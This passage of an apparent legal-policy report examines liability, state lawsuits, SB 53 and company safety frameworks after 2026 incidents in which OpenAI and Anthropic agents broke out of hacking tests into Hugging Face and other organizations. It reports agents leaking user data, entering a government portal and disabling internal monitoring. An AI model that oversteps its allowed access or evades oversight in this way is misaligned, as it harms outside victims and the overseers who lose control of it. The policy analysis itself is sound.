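The type of damage is a bigger problem. Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly staff time and repair costs, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers. Hugging Face could instead claim that OpenAI interfered with its property, but that claim normally requires intent. In California, the claimant must also show harm to the computers or to how they work.

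Alston & Bird mentions a California law under which a company can't escape civil liability just by saying that its AI acted autonomously. But Hugging Face would still have to prove the rest of its claim.

An employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, eNCA reports. But an AI agent is not an employee in law. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* adds that the rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort, which an AI agent can't do because it has no legal duties.

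Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging an AI agent and the company behind it by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, so that courts don't have to decide what the agent intended. A court would compare the agent's behavior with what the law expects of a careful person, and breaking into a company to find the answers to a test would fall short of that.

### What the agent happened to take

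The older bodies of law apply to the July intrusions only where the facts happen to fit. Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI was running an internal test, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Anti-discrimination law doesn't apply. Whether consumer protection law applies depends on what OpenAI had promised its customers.

How privacy law applies depends on whose data the models found. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) called the data known to be compromised by late July fairly benign, since it consisted of test answers. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has since admitted that its agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a nonpublic Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.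 The 53 users have a much more familiar claim than Hugging Face does, although the failure is similar, since in both cases an agent went where nobody had allowed it to go. A company guided by legal risk alone would have more reason to keep its agents away from personal data than to keep them inside the test.

### The states step in

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the company would not take legal action "at this time", and called for changes to US law. He could have decided against suing even if he thought the company had a strong case. Hugging Face and OpenAI were investigating the incident together, OpenAI had given Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defense, and a lawsuit could have cost more than the intrusion did.

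The organizations that Claude entered were even less likely to sue. A company can't sue over an intrusion it doesn't know about, and these organizations found out only because Anthropic told them. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months.

State governments acted instead. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI demanding that it keep all records of the intrusion, earlier intrusions and staff concerns about testing. Destroying those records could lead to court sanctions. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop this kind of test until it could show that it had the risks under control. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, but their only examples were consumer protection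 and data privacy statutes, which many attorneys general enforce, and they didn't mention the hacking act. Alabama followed with a subpoena on August 24, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

When eight states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over its promises about ChatGPT's safety, Iowa included a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Opsahl reports that Iowa and three other states accused OpenAI of violating their consumer fraud acts. Iowa's act covers deceptive and unfair practices connected with selling or advertising merchandise, so it is awkward to apply to an internal test. Iowa would have to connect the test to something OpenAI sells. One possible link is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released and which took part in the intrusion alongside the prototype.

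California's case against OpenAI centers on the intrusion. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from its risky practices. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

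Public nuisance fits this incident better than most claims, because the state doesn't have to find an injured person who wants to sue. A California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against lead paint manufacturers in 2017. But lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas much of the danger Bonta describes is what OpenAI's agents might do next. The profits will also be hard to calculate, since a test earns no money by itself.

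OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. Anthropic's incidents were similar in some ways, but its models got out through a connection someone had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's models broke through a barrier.

Failures that do little harm usually give nobody a legal claim. OpenAI's intrusion became a partial exception within four months, but only after Hugging Face caught it and made it public.

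### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Weil wants to make such claims much easier to win. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he argues that training and deploying advanced AI creates risks for people who have no dealings with the developer, and that the developer doesn't pay for those risks. He says strict liability would make the developer pay for the resulting harm.

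Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this group. A court would usually ask whether the activity is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The July intrusions caused no known physical harm. OpenAI's finding that its existing monitoring would have caught the problem helps to prove negligence, but it weakens the case for strict liability because it suggests that reasonable care can make these tests much safer.

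Weil's second proposal deals with disasters too large for any company to pay for. Since nobody could collect the damages afterward, he would have courts charge for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in cases where a similar failure did only limited harm. In simplified form,

> punitive damages = expected cost of the uninsurable disaster ÷ probability of a successful claim over a smaller accident

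Suppose a testing program has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, for an expected cost of $100 million. It also has a 5% chance of causing a small intrusion that costs the victim $1 million and leads to a successful claim. With ordinary damages, the developer's expected legal cost would be only $50,000. Punitive damages of $2 billion for the small intrusion would raise that by $100 million, which equals the expected cost of the disaster. They would also give a victim like Hugging Face a much stronger reason to sue.

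The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, the right award would be $200 million instead of $2 billion. Courts would also have to change their rules, because punitive damages normally require malice or something close to it. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 2,000 times the ordinary damages. A start-up that couldn't pay $2 billion would have no reason to fear the full amount. And if an accident injured nobody, there would be no successful claim to attach the damages to.

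Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a less radical change in September 2025, when they introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and allow federal product liability claims against their developers. This would help an injured ChatGPT user more than a company like Hugging Face, which would probably have to argue that a model in an internal test was already a product.

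### Would liability discourage testing and disclosure?

The newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that software has driven much of America's growth while largely free from tort liability, and that lawsuits could stop that growth. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to another critic, Kevin Frazier, who thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because the norms for AI are still forming. Both objections are weaker for tests of hacking skills with the safeguards off, which few software companies run. Calo also expects the argument from novelty to weaken. He told AFP that it shouldn't be so hard to prove that a developer could have anticipated such an incident now that it has begun to happen.

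The effect on disclosure is more worrying. Anthropic looked for intrusions that the victims had missed and published them. Suppose an intrusion costs the victim $1 million, and the victim has a 5% chance of discovering it without help. A developer that investigates and discloses the intrusion could owe $1 million, while one that never looks expects to pay $50,000. Strict liability doesn't close this gap, and punitive damages would make it far wider.

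Strict liability does have one advantage over negligence here. A claimant wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so the developer would have less reason to avoid writing down internal warnings. Under the current rules, Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their reasons before weakening a safeguard, since a record of careful analysis can be a defense against a charge of recklessness. But California's suit already cites OpenAI's published reports, including its admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

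A duty to report incidents, with a heavy penalty for hiding them, would address the problem more directly. Legislators have been reluctant to extend such duties to tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 23, would require developers to report some losses of control, but only outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its sponsors drafted the bill before the Hugging Face intrusion became public. They then cited the intrusion as an example of the danger, though the testing exception would probably have exempted it from reporting.

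The attorneys general instead told OpenAI to stop the tests. If developers stopped testing for long, they would know less about what their models can do before releasing them, and the first break-in might come from a model with millions of users. The demand in the letter is temporary, which makes it easier to defend.

### What the companies changed

Both companies made expensive changes. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026), and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

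Anthropic describes its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, confirm before every test that it was off, and watch the models in real time.

Neither company gives law or reputation as a reason for acting. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and cites the abilities of its next model, Astra. Anthropic blames failures in operational security and in its models' behavior. These explanations are plausible, but a company acting out of fear of lawsuits would be unlikely to say so. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), so it had investors to reassure. When California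 sued, OpenAI's spokesperson listed the new safeguards in the company's defense.

The timing doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI had tightened its controls by July 21, almost two weeks before the attorneys general sent their letter, but it didn't announce the slowdown in model development until August, after the letter. Its lawyers could have foreseen legal trouble from the day it identified its models.

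Anthropic's earlier work is more informative. In April, months before it knew of any intrusion, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, though no lawsuit had forced it to. The company says it was worried about attackers stealing its models and about the growing number of agents on its own systems. Both dangers would have hurt Anthropic itself. By its own account, the effort did not cover the tests run by outside partners, in which the three organizations were harmed.

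## Do companies act on AI risks before a law names them?

Anthropic's security work in April 2026 fits a longer pattern. Since 2023, the company and its main rivals have prepared for disasters that no law required them to prevent. This is hard to explain if companies attend to AI risks mainly because someone can sue over them.

### Promises that no law required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026). For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It promised to pause if it couldn't introduce them in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months.

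| Company | First version | Risks it covered | Original commitment | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons; models acting on their own | Pause training or release if safeguards fall short | Dropped the promise to pause in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Release a model only if its risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | In April 2025, stopped tracking persuasion and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
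| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Autonomy, biological threats, cyberattack, automated AI research | Draw up a response when a model nears a danger threshold | Added harmful manipulation in September 2025 |

Governments were already pressing the companies to act. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House that they would test their models for biological and cybersecurity risks, and that October an executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework that year, so the threat of federal regulation was probably not their only reason. Many had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one.

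To meet the standard in its own policy, Anthropic built classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025, although it wasn't certain that its models had reached the threshold that required them.

A company that writes its own rules can also loosen them. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous blog post from The AI Downside, makes this point about all three frameworks. In the month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic amended its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In its list of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits to some lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of others. It considered the danger minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months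 to six.

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. In February 2026, the company explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that US policymakers now cared more about competitiveness, and that a company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

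GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard and added regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. They have a point about the promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew as its models approached the higher thresholds. Such a promise matters most when keeping it would be expensive. If a regulator or claimant had been able to enforce it, Anthropic couldn't have withdrawn it on its own.

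### How much effort stands behind the promises?

Developers don't publish comparable counts of their safety staff. Even if they did, it would be hard to separate safety work from product work by job title, since an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions is also improving the product.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give a new safety team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Florida alleges that the team had received far less than promised.

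Anthropic's safety roadmap sets dates for its goals. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company planned to become as good at finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with several months of outsiders' results. Other goals were less demanding. One required only that Anthropic launch some ambitious security research projects, which it did. Anthropic sets these goals itself and grades its own progress.

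In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five large developers and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends, and paid less attention to bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations and copyright, compared with 6% of university papers.

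Researchers at AI developers wrote mostly about problems nobody could sue over, even though these companies faced nearly 30 copyright suits at the time and discrimination law is decades old. At first sight, this is close to the opposite of what we would expect if existing law steered which risks companies attend to.

But published research may be a poor measure of how much a company worries about lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues argue that developers have financial reasons not to look for or publicize findings that could hurt their products, and that releasing data about how people use their systems could expose them to liability. A developer worried about copyright would be more likely to hire lawyers and license books than to publish a paper on how often its model reproduces them. Alignment research also has commercial value, because customers want models that do what they ask. The universities'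 share was almost as low, even though they weren't being sued over chatbots, so part of the gap may reflect what AI researchers find interesting or which data they can get.

The study ended before the Raine family sued OpenAI. If companies have since published much more about suicide and emotional dependence, that would be good evidence that existing law steers which risks they attend to.

### What Anthropic told its investors

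Anthropic's filing to go public, dated October 26, 2026, names many risks that ordinary companies leave out. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The filing discusses chemical weapons, cyberattacks, misinformation and public opposition to data centers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, that AI could concentrate wealth and power, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

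Anthropic names at least four of the five risks that the 50 companies in the Maastricht sample never mentioned, including job losses and dangerous capabilities. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found only one passing reference to people relying too heavily on AI, and none to the loss of skills.

Chakravorti also observes that the filing presents the harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. For example, it describes the environmental effects of data centers as a reason regulators could impose new charges.

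Securities law may be one reason Anthropic's risk section is so long. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important omission from its registration statement, without proving that anyone was careless or dishonest. This gave Anthropic a strong legal reason to mention even remote dangers. But SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, filed under the same law with only 38 pages on risk.

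The length of a company's risk disclosure is a poor guide to how dangerous its business is. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words for its risk factors, while Meta used 15,600. The contents are more revealing. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models during security tests and admitted that the models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures.

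Anthropic also warns that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Florida had already used OpenAI's statements this way. Anthropic published its own anyway because, in this case, its duty to investors outweighed the incentive to stay silent.

### Conviction, customers, rivals and regulators

Many people at frontier developers sincerely fear a catastrophe. A researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Anthropic's structure gives this belief some weight in its decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no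 financial stake will elect most of the board.

Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of conviction. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the filing, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases. Liability doesn't explain the refusal well, because nobody could have sued Anthropic for agreeing to the government's terms, and neither does a wish for good relations with regulators.

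Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't determine how much a company will sacrifice for safety. A researcher resigned over safety. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic sounds like a normal business.

Safety can also attract customers, and Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts businesses by emphasizing it. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak data or obey attackers, but has little reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a weapon. A biotech company may even dislike the weapons safeguards if they block legitimate questions. Customers' demands therefore explain work on reliability better than work on weapons. Fear for reputation explains attention to more of the risks, since no developer wants the public to learn that its model helped with an attack.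 Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry, so it also has a reason to want its rivals to be careful.

Competition can lead companies to do more about AI risks or less. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and it credits the policy with encouraging similar frameworks and weapons classifiers elsewhere. But OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival did less, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because others hadn't made the same one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. Competition seems to explain why these frameworks are limited better than it explains why companies adopted them.

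Finally, a company may act early to influence the law. Anthropic says it hoped frameworks like its own would inform legislation, and legislators in California, New York and Europe have since required such frameworks. Companies thus helped to define compliance, as Edelman found they had with grievance procedures. In July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing but disagreed about the federal government's role.

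By September the same companies were planning their own standards body, modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The SEC supervises FINRA, whereas the new body would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without that oversight, it could still raise standards, but it could also give legislators an excuse to do nothing.

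These motives overlap, so a published framework can't show which of them matters most. Each does predict a different pattern of spending:

| Motive | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Conviction | A company keeps paying for safeguards that outsiders can't see, even after rivals drop theirs |
| Reputation | Spending follows news coverage more closely than it follows danger |
| Customers' demands | Spending follows the terms that customers put in contracts |
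| Competition | Companies add or remove safeguards soon after a rival does |
| Influence over regulation | Spending falls when a bill fails |
| Fear of lawsuits | Spending rises when a court accepts a new kind of claim |

To answer this question, researchers would need each company's monthly spending on each risk, which no developer publishes. The dates of public commitments are a weak substitute. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI, on September 29, 2024. Sixteen days later, Anthropic released a longer and more detailed version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This timing is slight evidence that Anthropic didn't write the policy only to head off the bill, although most of the work must have come before the veto.

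### What changes when a law names the risk?

A year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply.

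| Law or code | Risks it names | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models; loss of control | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks, much as in California | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | In force from January 1, 2027 |
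| Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophic risks, much as in California | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

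SB 53's framework requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that they cover five to eight companies. It also states that no current model exceeds the compute threshold, but developers act as though the requirements already apply. Anthropic, for example, has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet them.

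California's definition of a catastrophe leaves out most of the failures that people have sued over. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, so dozens of separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot wouldn't qualify.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, but it still has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

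The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, has no statutory penalties. On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check. If a company advertised an audit that never took place, it could still face a deception claim.

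### What companies did after January 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law gives developers a reason to make fewer promises, because California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. ZwillGen adds that misleading statements can now bring civil liability. Anthropic now keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy and describes its roadmap goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

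SB 53 is unlikely to have been the original cause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, says its author had been pushing for the change for about a year, starting well before California enacted the law. The author also felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, a complaint companies often make about laws. SB 53 may still have influenced how Anthropic worded its new goals.

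Other changes went beyond what California requires. Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also gave employees more ways to report violations of the policy. SB 53 may have prompted this last change, since it requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, but Anthropic presented the change as part of the same rewrite.

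In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had complied. Before SB 53, an accusation like this could have embarrassed OpenAI, but California would have needed another law, such as its ban on deceptive practices, to act on it.

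The law applied less well to the break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion caused neither. OpenAI might have had to report it under another part of the law's definition of a reportable incident, which covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. But that part excludes some behavior during tests and applies only if the behavior shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. When California sued over the intrusion, it relied mainly on much older laws against public nuisance and deception.

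Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for requiring developers to disclose what they intend to do without verifying that they do it. Illinois's audits are meant to fill this gap, but they don't start until 2028. It is too early to judge SB 53 by how many accidents it has prevented, since the catastrophes it covers are rare. The changes so far are mostly in documents, reporting channels and wording.

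### A wider list or a new short one?

These rules make companies attend to a wider range of risks than older bodies of law do. Nobody could bring a product liability claim merely because a model might help someone make a weapon, but developers must now assess that danger even if no harm has occurred.

The rules add little to what developers were already doing. Developers' first frameworks covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and legislators borrowed that list. Writing it into law makes it harder for companies to drop those subjects but gives them no reason to look for others. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* recommends that companies consider the Californian and European rules together. Doing so saves work, but also makes it likely that one short list will guide developers everywhere.

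Manipulation is an exception. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025. In July, the EU code named harmful manipulation as one of its four specified risks, and in September Google DeepMind added it to its framework. Google had signed the code, so the timing suggests that naming a risk can bring it back to a company's attention. But Google had studied manipulation for years and might have added it anyway.

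Attention to AI risks also narrows for reasons other than law. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' interest in bias had waned by March 2025, before the EU published its code or California passed SB 53. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition because they wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and leave the broader subjects to other bodies.

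In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticize the EU code's list of four specified risks for omitting discrimination and hallucinations. Both the AI Act and an appendix to the code count harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk. Developers are supposed to consider other risks too, under a general step for identifying them, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that they will in practice. They point out that a popular model that is biased can spread the same bias through hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

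They trace part of the problem to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Older models can discriminate too. On the most plausible reading, a risk counts only if advanced models make it significantly worse, so a bias that is equally bad in old and new models would not count, however many people it harmed. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, has no such limit and names fundamental rights directly.

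The argument for a short list is that it makes the duties enforceable. During the negotiations over the code, one concern was that broad duties on fundamental rights would create uncertainty and make costs hard to predict. With four named risks, a regulator can ask for four assessments, and a developer can't claim it misunderstood what to assess. Hacker and colleagues accept a similar argument for using a clear threshold to decide which models the rules cover, since this can spare small companies and focus enforcement, but they don't think the argument justifies limiting which risks count.

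Naming a risk in law doesn't make it measurable, so the case for enforceability is weaker than it looks. Anthropic found that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but these results neither rule out danger nor prove it. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Discrimination is easier to measure in some settings. For example, anyone with each group's pass rates can apply the four-fifths rule to a hiring tool in minutes.

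A better argument for leaving discrimination off the list is that existing law already covers it. A general-purpose model has no pass rates to compare until someone builds a hiring tool with it, and the rules for hiring tools can then apply. But those rules mostly govern the company that builds or uses the tool, which may be unable to fix a bias in the underlying model. If ten vendors build on the same biased model, each may have to correct the problem separately, while the developer that could correct it for all of them has only a general duty to consider it.
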